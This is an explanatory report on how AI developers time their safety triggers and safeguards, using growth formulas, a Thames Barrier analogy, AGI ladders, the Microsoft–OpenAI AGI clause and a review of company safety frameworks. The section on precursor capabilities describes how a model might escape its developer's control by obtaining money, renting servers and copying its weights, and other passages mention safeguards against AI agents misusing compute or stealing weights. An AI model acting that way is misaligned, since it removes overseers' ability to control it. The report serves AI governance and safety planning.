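If effective compute grows g-fold each year, it grows by a factor of g<sup>t</sup> in t years. A buffer of factor b is used up when g<sup>t</sup> equals b, so it lasts

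t = ln(b) / ln(g) years.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July, uses the ninefold yearly increase as an example of normal progress. At double the rate, a year brings as much progress as two normal years, and the increase is 9 × 9 = 81-fold. These are illustrations, not measurements, but they show how quickly a buffer can shrink:

| | Ninefold a year | 81-fold a year |
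|---|---|---|
| How long a fourfold buffer lasts | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Buffer needed for an 8-month response | 4.3-fold | 19-fold |
| Buffer needed for a 12-month response | 9-fold | 81-fold |

If a developer needs eight months to respond, a fourfold buffer would run out about two weeks too soon at the normal pace. At double the pace, it would cover less than half of those eight months.

As with raw computation, a developer can estimate effective compute in advance and see whether a planned model would use up the whole buffer. It still has to work out how much dangerous ability a given increase in effective compute brings. Buffers of the same size on different scales can also last for different lengths of time. If task length doubles every 131 days, a fourfold buffer in task length lasts about 8.6 months, a month longer than the fourfold compute buffer at the normal pace.

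### Jumps between model generations

Both formulas treat progress as a smooth curve, but developers produce models one at a time. If the current model is just below the trigger and the next one multiplies capability by more than the buffer, that next model will be past the danger level as soon as it exists, and the trigger will fire with no warning time.

Suppose a safeguard has a response time of four months and capability doubles every four months. The formula puts the trigger at K/2. If the developer produces a new generation every six months, each generation is about 2.8 times as capable as the last. A model at 0.45 K stays below the trigger, and its successor arrives six months later at 1.27 K. To prevent this, the developer can round the response time up to a whole number of generations, which here means using six months instead of four and setting the trigger at K/2.8.

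Rounding up is enough only if each generation stays on the trend, and some do not. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. METR estimated time horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A doubling time of 131 days would have raised the estimate by a factor of about 1.5 in that period, but it rose by a factor of 2.4, which is 1.6 times the trend's prediction. To allow for one such surprise, a developer would divide its trigger by a further 1.6, lowering it from K/8 to about K/13.

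Cotra warns against taking the 12-hour estimate literally because its confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The increase was very small if the lower end is right and about thirteenfold if the upper end is. In the latter case, a single release could have carried a model from just below K/8 to well past K.

Sudden jumps and faster trends call for different corrections but can be hard to tell apart. A one-off jump removes a fixed part of the developer's buffer once, while a steeper trend shortens d, so the necessary correction grows with the response time. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a chart of Anthropic's models. The public releases alone could suggest one large step at a model called Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise unchanged, but he argues that the chart shows a lasting acceleration when the company's unreleased models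 are included.

The chart also shows that a trigger checked only at public release may fire months late, so a developer has to apply its triggers to unreleased models. Testing partly trained versions of a model can catch a jump while it is happening, but this leaves the developer only the rest of the training run to respond, which is too little time for most of the safeguards described above.

### When progress speeds up after the trigger fires

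A developer that has set its trigger correctly can still run out of time if progress accelerates. In the first example, the doubling time is six months, the response time is twelve months and the trigger is at K/4. Six months after the trigger fires, the best model is at K/2. If progress then doubles in speed, the next doubling takes only three months. The best model reaches the danger level nine months after the trigger fires, three months before the safeguard is ready.

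Something like this has been happening at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company examining internal data and interviewing employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

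If a danger level approached at the same accelerated rate, a twelve-month buffer would last about six months, or between four and eight across the confidence interval. The estimate for all developers together was lower, at 1.4 times the earlier rate, which would leave between eight and nine months. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. Outsiders checking whether a company's triggers are early enough may therefore be using an outdated doubling time.

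*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes how acceleration could also build on itself, with better models speeding up researchers, who would then produce still better models sooner. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 80 percent as long as the one before, three doublings take 4 + 3.2 + 2.6 = 9.8 months instead of 12. If that pattern continued indefinitely, all future doublings would occur within 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 months. Any safeguard with a longer response time would then be late unless its trigger had already fired, however high the danger level.

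No real trend could follow that pattern forever, and there are reasons to expect it to weaken. Cotra points out that new improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace requires more and more help from AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the speed-up so far disproves the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold progress back, but he still finds it plausible that a shortage will do so later. Whether or not the trend weakens, a doubling time from last year's data may be too long.

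AI can speed up work on safeguards too, but probably not by as much. Cotra estimates that researchers must work four to nine times as fast to double the overall pace of research progress, because experiments also need computing power. The same reasoning applies to safeguards, which also include steps that faster engineers cannot shorten much. Concrete has to set, a chip factory takes months to make a chip, and investigators have to wait for answers from a candidate's references.

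In the earlier example, a twelve-month response and a four-month doubling time put the trigger at K/8. Suppose half of the eight-month lead time is engineering and half is construction and vetting, and AI makes the engineering four times as fast but also cuts the doubling time to two months. The engineering then takes one month instead of four, and the response time falls to nine months. Those nine months contain four and a half doublings, so the trigger has to move down to about K/23. With a two-month doubling time but no faster engineering, it would be K/64.

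To keep the trigger at K/8, the developer would have to respond within six months. The wait for a test, the decision, and the construction and vetting alone take eight months, so even instant engineering would not be enough. The developer could save more time by testing continuously, deciding its response in advance, and finishing the construction and vetting before the trigger fires.

Filters on use should benefit more from AI, because building them is mostly software work. But some steps take a fixed amount of time. A company that cut short a trial like Anthropic's, in which outsiders attacked the filters for two months, would learn less from it.

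### How London plans its flood defences

Flood planners in London have used the same calculation for years, with sea level in place of capability. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, protects the city from storm tides. As the sea rises, the Barrier will eventually become inadequate, and its replacement will take decades to plan and build. The Environment Agency, the public body leading the work, therefore sets a date for the decision by counting back from when it expects to need the new defences. Its plan, Thames Estuary 2100, dates from 2012, and the agency published the first full revision in 2023.

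The plan first defines physical thresholds. According to the fact sheet *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), the new or improved barrier must be finished before the river has more than a 0.1 percent chance in any year of reaching 6.5 metres above the national reference height at the Barrier. For the river walls upstream, the threshold is an average of 50 Barrier closures a year, because more frequent use would leave too little time for maintenance. Planners then use sea level projections to estimate when the estuary will reach each threshold.

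For the barrier, that date is 2070. Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, last updated in December 2025, explains that detailed design and construction take many years, so the agency has to choose among seven options by 2040. The subtraction is simple:

2070 − 30 years = 2040.

The 2023 revision changed two of the main dates, as Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* sets out:

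| Step | Original plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Finish first raising of downstream defences | 2040 | 2040 |
| Finish first raising of upstream defences | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the future barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the future barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |

The two changes had different causes. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the sea was rising about as fast as the original plan had assumed, so there was no reason to move the danger date of 2070. But the estimated lead time had grown from 20 years to 30, so the agency brought the barrier decision forward by ten years to allow enough time for planning and approval. For the upstream walls, the threshold itself came closer because the Barrier was closing more often.

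The agency also raised its estimate of the planning time for the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15, although the deadline for the walls stayed at 2040. AI developers have much less experience with SL5 than engineers have with river walls, so they should expect to make similar corrections.

Planners deal with uncertainty by calculating the decision date more than once. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* includes a diagram with one decision point for the best estimate of sea-level rise and another that allows for uncertainty in the projection. An AI developer can likewise calculate one date using a short doubling time and another using a long one, though it still has to choose how unlikely a scenario to prepare for. If projections change, the Environment Agency moves the deadlines but keeps the required heights of the defences.

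To keep all its options open, the agency plans to secure land for every possible barrier site until it has chosen one, because demand for land along the estuary is high and the planning process is slow. An AI company that builds shielded halls before it knows whether it will need SL5 is also keeping an option open.

Thirty years may still be too short. In the press article *Before the flood*, a critic of the plan points out that the existing Barrier took 31 years to complete after the flood of 1953 and objects to the agency's "wait-and-see attitude". If a replacement took as long after a decision in 2040, it would open a year late.

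The Environment Agency has two advantages over an AI developer. It can read the water level from a gauge, and the sea rises slowly. Its *Taking an adaptive approach* describes a review every five years and an updated plan every ten. Five years is a sixth of the barrier's lead time. At the same proportion, a developer whose safeguard takes eight months to build would have to recalculate its trigger about every six weeks.

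## Why do ladders of AGI progress need no lead time?

A scale of AI progress needs lead time only if someone has to act before a system reaches a certain level. The best-known scales are descriptive ladders, which require no action from anyone. They classify systems by how far they have come towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. These ladders are easy to confuse with the capability thresholds in developers' frameworks, because both sort models by what they can do.

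### Google DeepMind's levels and OpenAI's stages

Google DeepMind's ladder, the "Levels of AGI", dates from November 2023. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares a system's performance with that of people, and separately considers whether it performs that well on one narrow task or across a wide range of tasks.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software |
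| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The Go program AlphaGo |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

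"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a model's written English is compared only with that of literate, fluent speakers. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues expect "most" to mean a very high percentage, though probably not 100, and they propose no benchmark. In September 2023, they rated ChatGPT and its rivals at Level 1 and rated no general system higher. Their September 2025 revision renames Level 4, originally "Virtuoso", but keeps the 2023 ratings.

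Reaching a level does not oblige anyone to act, although Morris and colleagues do link levels to risks. They expect job losses at Level 3 and place many of the most extreme dangers at Levels 4 and 5. A second scale describes autonomy, from people working without AI to AI acting alone. Greater capability "unlocks" more autonomy, but designers may choose less. Morris and colleagues contrast their levels with Anthropic's policy, which attaches protective measures to its levels. They suggest that a future AGI benchmark could include test items matched to Anthropic's levels, which would tie the ladder to specific risks and safeguards.

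OpenAI's ladder is shorter and vaguer. PYMNTS reported that the company showed it to employees on 9 July 2024 and planned to share it with investors. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the wording of the internal document, and Quartz adds details for the second and third stages.

| Stage | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | Converse in ordinary language |
| 2: Reasoners | Solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate but no tools |
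| 3: Agents | Take actions for a user, for several days |
| 4: Innovators | Aid in invention |
| 5: Organizations | Do the work of an organization |

At the time, OpenAI placed itself at the first stage and thought it was close to the second. The stage definitions contain no test, percentile or required action. Fortune (2024) pointed out that they also do not show which stage counts as AGI.

### The argument and its premises

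The case against giving these ladders a lead time has three premises:

1. A lead time is necessary only where someone must finish an action by a deadline.
2. A description does not, by itself, require anyone to act.
3. The levels of these ladders are only descriptions.

It follows that the levels need no lead time, and that a correct label is still correct if it arrives late.

The trigger formula, K × 2<sup>−R/d</sup>, links lead time to deadlines. If nobody has to respond, the response time R is zero and the factor is 1, so the label can wait until a system reaches K, regardless of how fast progress is. Some actions, such as telling the public what AI can do, have no deadline but are still better done sooner. Without a date to count back from, nobody can calculate a minimum lead time for them.

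A description alone doesn't require action, because the reason to act also depends on other things. People who hear that a building is on fire usually have good reason to leave, but firefighters who set an empty house alight for training can hear the same words and carry on.

The premise most open to dispute is that the levels are only descriptions. Morris and colleagues want each level to eventually include benchmarks, known risks and changes in how people work with AI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward `human-level' problem solving* presents OpenAI's stages as part of an effort to explain the company's thinking about safety. Still, a list of expected risks is a prediction rather than a commitment to act, and OpenAI keeps its promises about safeguards in a separate document, its Preparedness Framework. If either set of levels included a commitment to take specific actions at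 a given level, the premise would fail for that level.

However, a label remains reliable only if it names the system and the date. "ChatGPT was at Level 1 in September 2023" will still be true in 2030, whereas "No system has reached Level 2" becomes false as soon as one does. Yet the September 2025 revision still marks Level 2 "not yet achieved", two years after the ratings.

### When people plan by a ladder

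People do use ladders to make plans, as the designers intend. Morris and colleagues hope that their levels will give regulators clear criteria, much as the standard levels of driving automation did for self-driving cars. Suppose a government decides to have a retraining programme running by the time AI reaches Level 3, because Morris and colleagues expect mass job losses at that level. If the Level 3 label is correct but comes two years late, workers lose their jobs with no programme to help them.

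But the deadline in this example comes from the government's plan. If the programme takes three years to set up, the government needs three years' warning of Level 3, while a statistics office that prints the current level in its yearbook needs no warning. Both use the same ladder and the same level, so the difference in lead time must come from what each intends to do. The government would have the same deadline without the ladder, because the job losses would still happen.

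If the publishers of a ladder know that governments rely on their ratings, they should still update them promptly and be open about the uncertainty. Planners should be wary of using a general level to prepare for a specific danger. Morris and colleagues warn that a model might acquire strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning. A safeguard against chemical weapons triggered only at Level 3 could then come too late, even if someone announced the level on the day a model reached it.

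### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For almost seven years, a definition of AGI had legal consequences worth billions of dollars. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it obtained rights only to OpenAI's pre-AGI technology. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI, according to an OpenAI page quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained*. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that the exclusion was meant to keep such a powerful technology out of commercial use.

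Nearly the same words had been in OpenAI's charter since 2018 as part of its mission, but they could end a licence only once two companies wrote them into a contract. The clause is therefore a plan based on a description, like the retraining programme, and its deadlines came from the contract.

Nothing had to be built to end Microsoft's licence, so it could legally have ended on the day AGI was declared. But a late declaration would have defeated the purpose of the clause, since Microsoft could have been selling AGI in the meantime. Microsoft would also have wanted years of warning to replace the OpenAI models in its products.

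A later condition made late recognition of AGI more likely. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* relays a report by The Information that AGI would also require systems able to earn early investors about $100 billion. Evidence of such profits could arrive long after the capability, and OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* described a legal dispute as almost inevitable because the agreement was so opaque.

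The companies have since rewritten the terms twice. The table compares Microsoft's announcements of October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and 27 April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI (2026) published the April terms in almost identical words.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | Not mentioned |
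| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", with a total cap |
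| Selling OpenAI's models through other clouds | Access for developers only through Microsoft's Azure until AGI, with some exceptions | Any cloud, though products normally appear on Azure first |

Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI's payments continued until the panel gave its verdict, so a slow panel would have cost the company money. Unlike a theft of model weights, that loss could be reversed, because a contract can provide for refunds.

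As late as February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI stated jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. The April announcement does not mention AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, infers from the new wording on revenue that the clause no longer applies, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, reads it the same way. The wording leaves little doubt that the clause no longer affects the payments, but the announcement does not settle whether it still affects the research rights.

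Where the new terms apply, calendar dates have replaced the milestone, so both companies can plan backward from 2030 and 2032 without agreeing on what AGI is. OpenAI has also set itself the goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that Altman and the company's chief scientist intend to define what that means when the time comes. Because there is no test yet for whether the goal has been met, it could not serve as a trigger either.

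### Turning a level into a trigger

To make a level of a ladder into a workable trigger, someone has to add a named action, a responsible party, a response time, a testing schedule and a buffer. Suppose a developer has already prepared for SL5 security. It decides that a model at Level 3, "Expert AGI", would be so attractive to foreign states that its weights need SL5 from the moment they exist. Level 3 is then the danger level for this safeguard. The developer and the figures below are invented.

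| Addition | The developer's choice |
|---|---|
| Named action | Activate SL5 and move the weights and the training into it |
| Responsible party | The chief executive gives the order; the head of security carries it out |
| Response time | 8 months, as for the prepared developer described earlier |
| Schedule of tests | Monthly, including unreleased models and those still in training |
| Buffer | Eight months of expected progress below Level 3 |

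The ladder doesn't include a test, so the developer also needs one. It could adapt the one in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to the levels. The paper divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. People and AI systems are given the same tasks, and each system's score is the percentage of people it beats. The comparison group is a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Level 3 refers to skilled adults, so the developer has to recruit a more skilled group.

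It must then decide what "most tasks" means. If it requires the 90th percentile in nine of the ten faculties, it can track only the model's second-lowest score, because once that score reaches the 90th percentile, at least nine faculties have reached it.

Percentiles are a poor scale for measuring speed, since they bunch together in the middle and spread out at the top. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the developer can use standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. The 90th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations above the median. If the model's second-lowest score rises by 0.1 standard deviations a month, it gains 0.8 in eight months, so the trigger belongs at

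1.28 − 0.8 = 0.48 standard deviations above the median,

or about the 68th percentile. If progress is half as fast again, the trigger falls to about the 53rd.

Acting at the median, which is Level 2 under the same nine-in-ten rule, would be simpler. At the original pace, this gives almost 13 months' warning, nearly five more than the developer needs. The gap from Level 3 to Level 4 is shorter, about ten months. The method can't estimate the gap from Level 4 to Level 5, because Level 5 depends on the best person alive rather than a percentile. Nobody designed these gaps as buffers, so a developer that uses one level as the warning for the next has to check each gap against its own response time.

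The developer could not yet run this trigger, because it requires nine faculties out of ten and at least four lack adequate tests. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing benchmarks for metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), attention, learning and social cognition.

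## What do developers' safety frameworks do to get early warning?

Safety frameworks provide early warning mainly by requiring frequent model testing and by setting the test scores that trigger an alarm below the danger level. They rarely base the test frequency or the alarm scores on how long a safeguard takes to build, so a developer can follow its framework exactly, get the warning as planned and still have no safeguard ready.

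Some frameworks don't set a trigger for early warning. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that nine of the twelve frameworks it compares set out when or how often the developer will test its models. In one of the nine, Amazon promises to apply safeguards when tests show that a model has crossed a critical threshold. Read literally, this promise puts the trigger at the danger level itself.

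### How often developers test

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed the company to testing after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and also every three months. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), a critical commentary followed by a discussion with Anthropic staff, quotes the rule. Anthropic included the three-month interval because a model can improve without a large new training run, through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or better tools.

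In October 2024, Anthropic changed the rule to require a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other work to draw out a model's abilities. It explained that testing every three months had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. It had also finished one round of testing three days late. Anthropic kept the six-month rule in the May 2025 version of its policy, but has since restructured the policy.

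The longer interval reduces warning time. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic assumed that the computation used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year and that better algorithms added a further factor of 2.8. At that pace, effective compute quadruples in just under seven months, so under the old rule the three-month limit would usually have come first. Doubling the limit adds up to three months to the response time. In the earlier example, with a twelve-month response and a four-month doubling time, adding the full three months would require the developer to lower its trigger from K/8 to about K/13.

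Anthropic also promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due. The commentary's author points out that a company might check after five and a half months, find nothing due, and not check again until seven and a half months. The author accepts that Anthropic meant six months as the maximum, but wanted a promise that outsiders could hold Anthropic to.

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Since February 2025, the company has promised only to test its most powerful models regularly, with extra tests for any model that seems to be an exceptional advance. It may test more often in practice than it did before, but outsiders can no longer calculate the longest possible gap between tests.

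OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties tests to releases. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and updates with unexpectedly large gains. The company also tests a partly trained model if its forecasts suggest a severe risk during development. Because it now releases models so often, OpenAI relies on quick automated tests and uses slower expert studies to check them. Tests tied to a release can come too late for securing model weights, which must be protected during training.

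### Alarm scores below the danger level

Google DeepMind calls its danger levels "critical capability levels" and has early warning tests for them. Each test has an alert threshold, a score below the critical level. A model's reaching the threshold should mean that it may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. When a model reaches the threshold, the company draws up a response plan.

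A buffer defined this way covers only the wait for the next evaluation, leaving no time to decide on a safeguard or build it. Take the developer that tests every three months, needs one month to decide and takes eight months to build. If a model sets off the alert at one test and reaches the danger level just before the next, the safeguard will be six months late. Google DeepMind could choose a lower score to allow for building time, but its framework does not require this.

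Anthropic's 2025 policy created a buffer by requiring the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, barring surprising advances in widely available ways of improving it. If the company could not show this, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. An Anthropic employee explains in the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that staff called the dangerous capability itself the "red line" and the score at which they could no longer rule it out a "yellow line".

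The distance between the two lines depends on how informative the tests are. With a crude test, staff become unsure early on whether a model is dangerous, which gives them a long warning. A better test lets them rule out danger until the model is much closer to it. Anthropic's warning time could therefore shrink as its tests improve, even if the safeguards take just as long to build.

A yellow line also has to be easier to reach than the red line. Anthropic's first policy set one threshold at success on more than half of a class of autonomous tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The company later used five tasks, originally meant as examples of that class, as its yellow line. A commenter in the same discussion objected that a model might not pass this test before it reaches the original threshold. A model that can do exactly half of all such tasks has a 50 percent chance of passing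 two or fewer of the five. The commenter acknowledged that counting a task as passed after one success in ten attempts might make the test sensitive enough.

OpenAI sets scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, adds "appropriate safety margins" but gives no number. Its example is that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Like Anthropic's rule, this protects against measurement errors, and any time it provides for building safeguards is accidental.

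### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets different deadlines for two levels of dangerous capability. A model has High capability if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has Critical capability if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model could help a novice make a known weapon, while a Critical model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or could make a weapon from start to finish without human help.

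For a model rated High, OpenAI requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. If the danger is hacking, it also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. For a model rated Critical, safeguards must work during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

Postponing a release does not make up for late Critical safeguards, so these need the earlier trigger, yet OpenAI has defined them least. The 2025 framework does not specify what would meet the Critical standard, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified this. Until then, nobody can estimate how long the safeguards would take to build.

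The framework's one rule about when to begin is that if a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, OpenAI will start work on the safeguards even before it formally decides that the model has crossed it. This is a useful trigger for preparation, but it sets no minimum lead time. A crossing might appear likely two years ahead or only two weeks ahead, and starting work at either point would satisfy the rule.

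The first Critical finding came in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in an upcoming model, Astra. Eleven days later, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), much of the work on Astra was still on hold while staff moved it to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

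Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) could continue. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. These changes move safeguard deadlines forward into training, so OpenAI will also have to start building the safeguards earlier.

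### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator changes only after the event it measures. Unemployment, for example, often keeps rising after a recession ends. A leading indicator, such as orders for new machinery, tends to change before the event.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement has a leading indicator and a lagging indicator, and a model crosses the threshold if it meets either. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that produces a generational improvement, like the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks). This pace must be sustainable for several months.

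Suppose "several months" means six. At five times the 2024 pace, those six months contain

6 × 5 = 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace,

or about six generations of four weeks each. OpenAI's stated worry is that new capabilities and risks could emerge too fast for its oversight to keep up. That problem begins, at the latest, when progress reaches five times its old pace, but the indicator does not count until six months later. Its warning time is therefore minus six months. Even a safeguard that took no time to build would be six months late.

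The calculation leaves out the period when progress speeds up to five times its old pace, and any further acceleration afterwards. OpenAI promises to halt development at this point, and it could do so quickly. But by then it would have six new generations of models, whose weights need protection that may take years to build.

OpenAI could require a shorter period, but the alarm would then be less reliable, because one fast generation might be luck or the result of work that began much earlier. The framework also does not define how to measure whether two generational improvements are equal, and disputes about this could delay the alarm further.

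Anthropic's 2024 policy used a lower multiple. One of its thresholds would be met if the effective compute of the world's best model grew as much in one year as it would in two years of average progress. Anthropic estimated average growth at about 35-fold a year, including improvements made after training, so two years' worth is roughly a thousandfold. A projected increase of that size also counted, so the threshold could be met before the year was over.

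Without a projection, this indicator lags too. According to the commentary, by the time anyone observes a thousandfold increase over the past year, progress will already be faster than that. For example, if the pace rises steadily over a year from normal to three times normal, the average for the year is twice the normal pace, but the pace at the end is three times normal. The commentary adds that developers cannot observe effective compute directly and have to infer it from noisy test results.

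OpenAI's leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, is useful because staff can look for it in a single model before that model has sped anything up. The warning lasts from the agent's arrival until the acceleration that follows, which could be a short time because a company with such an agent will want to use it immediately. OpenAI also names no test for the indicator. And because the agent is part of the definition of Critical, the indicator gives no advance warning of the Critical level.

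The best early warning in this category is the High level, which a model reaches when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI places this milestone before Critical because safeguards take time. It says that by High it needs to have made significant progress on the large investments in safety research, operations and security that Critical will require. However, the only safeguards it requires at High are security controls, and it does not define "significant progress" or estimate how long the remaining work will take.

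### Precursor capabilities

A precursor capability is an ability that a model needs, or usually gains, on the way to a more dangerous one. For example, before a model could keep itself running outside a company's control, it would probably have to obtain money, rent servers and copy its weights to them. Tests for these abilities can give developers warning before a model has the more dangerous one.

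Pistillo recommends that frameworks adopt precursors as a clearer and more complete set of measures. Standards bodies would draw up a common list, and the Frontier Model Forum could start by seeking agreement among developers. In related work with Charlotte Stix, Pistillo sorts precursors into zones by their distance from a red line. Developers would tell government AI safety institutes about a precursor as soon as internal tests revealed it, so that governments also had time to prepare.

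Anthropic already used a precursor of this kind in its 2025 policy, which set a checkpoint at the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model below the checkpoint could not have reached either of the company's thresholds for automated AI research, so Anthropic did not need to test for those separately. The company aimed to have its ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached the checkpoint, although the policy did not strictly require it until a model could replace an entry-level researcher.

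This checkpoint made the deadline earlier, which is necessary for safeguards that take a long time to implement. For example, if replacing a researcher required 160-hour tasks, models would take about 19 months to get there from the top of the checkpoint's range, at METR's doubling time of 131 days. But Anthropic described the early deadline as an aim and set no date for starting work.

Precursors give reliable warning only if models acquire them in a predictable order, with enough time between them. A single new generation might gain several at once. A model might also reach the dangerous ability by another route, for instance by using a stolen account instead of earning money to rent a server. A developer would need to measure the gaps over several generations before relying on them as buffers.

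### Two thresholds for automated AI research

A scheme from outside the companies comes closest to stating a lead time. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two thresholds and lists the safeguards that should be ready before each. The paper reports the results of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and government.

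| | Threshold One | Threshold Two |
|---|---|---|
| What AI agents can do | Automate most of a developer's internal research and engineering | Rapidly improve AI to catastrophic capabilities |
| More exact definition | Losing the agents would cost more productivity than laying off half the engineers and researchers | Within about a year, using less than 100 times the training computation of leading developers and only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills |
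| Safeguards due by then | Thorough human understanding of how the company trains and tests its AI; tools to detect serious misuse of computing power by AI agents | Rapid disclosure of catastrophic risks to the government; security against theft by AI systems, insiders and very well-resourced attackers |

Clymer and colleagues say that most of these safety practices need more than two years of preparation. They conclude that work should start immediately, which means that no test result is needed to trigger it. Their paper also includes a projection that AI agents might complete week-long software tasks by early 2027. A company that began work when the paper appeared in spring 2025 would not have finished preparing for most of the practices by then.

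For Threshold One, developers can watch how much code AI agents write, how well they do tasks that take researchers weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them. Clymer and colleagues expect these signs to build gradually, and recommend strengthening controls step by step as automation increases. They propose no specific measure for Threshold Two because they doubt anyone can say in advance what evidence would predict a rapid acceleration.

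Threshold One cannot serve as a timed warning for Threshold Two, because the two might arrive together, and Threshold Two might never arrive if AI cannot improve rapidly through software alone. Clymer and colleagues describe both as "communication tools, not triggers for action", and companies are not obliged to follow them. The two-year estimate is a general judgement and is not broken down by safeguard.

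### Which frameworks state a lead time?

None of the company frameworks in the table states how long a safeguard takes to build. The last two columns show that developers say much more about when a safeguard must work.

| Framework | Signal | Buffer | Stated lead time | When safeguards are due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months | Test scores meant to fall below the threshold | None | Before further scaling or deployment |
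| Anthropic, October 2024 to 2025 | Full assessment after a fourfold rise or six months of fine-tuning and similar work | Threshold counts as crossed if the company cannot rule it out | None | Before deployment or further scaling, with interim measures if late |
| Anthropic's checkpoint, 2025 | Software tasks of two to eight hours | Distance to automating an entry-level researcher; no size given | None | ASL-3 security in place or nearly so at the checkpoint, as an aim |
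| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Tests after a sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | Alarm score set to cover the gap between tests | None | Set by a response plan after the alarm |
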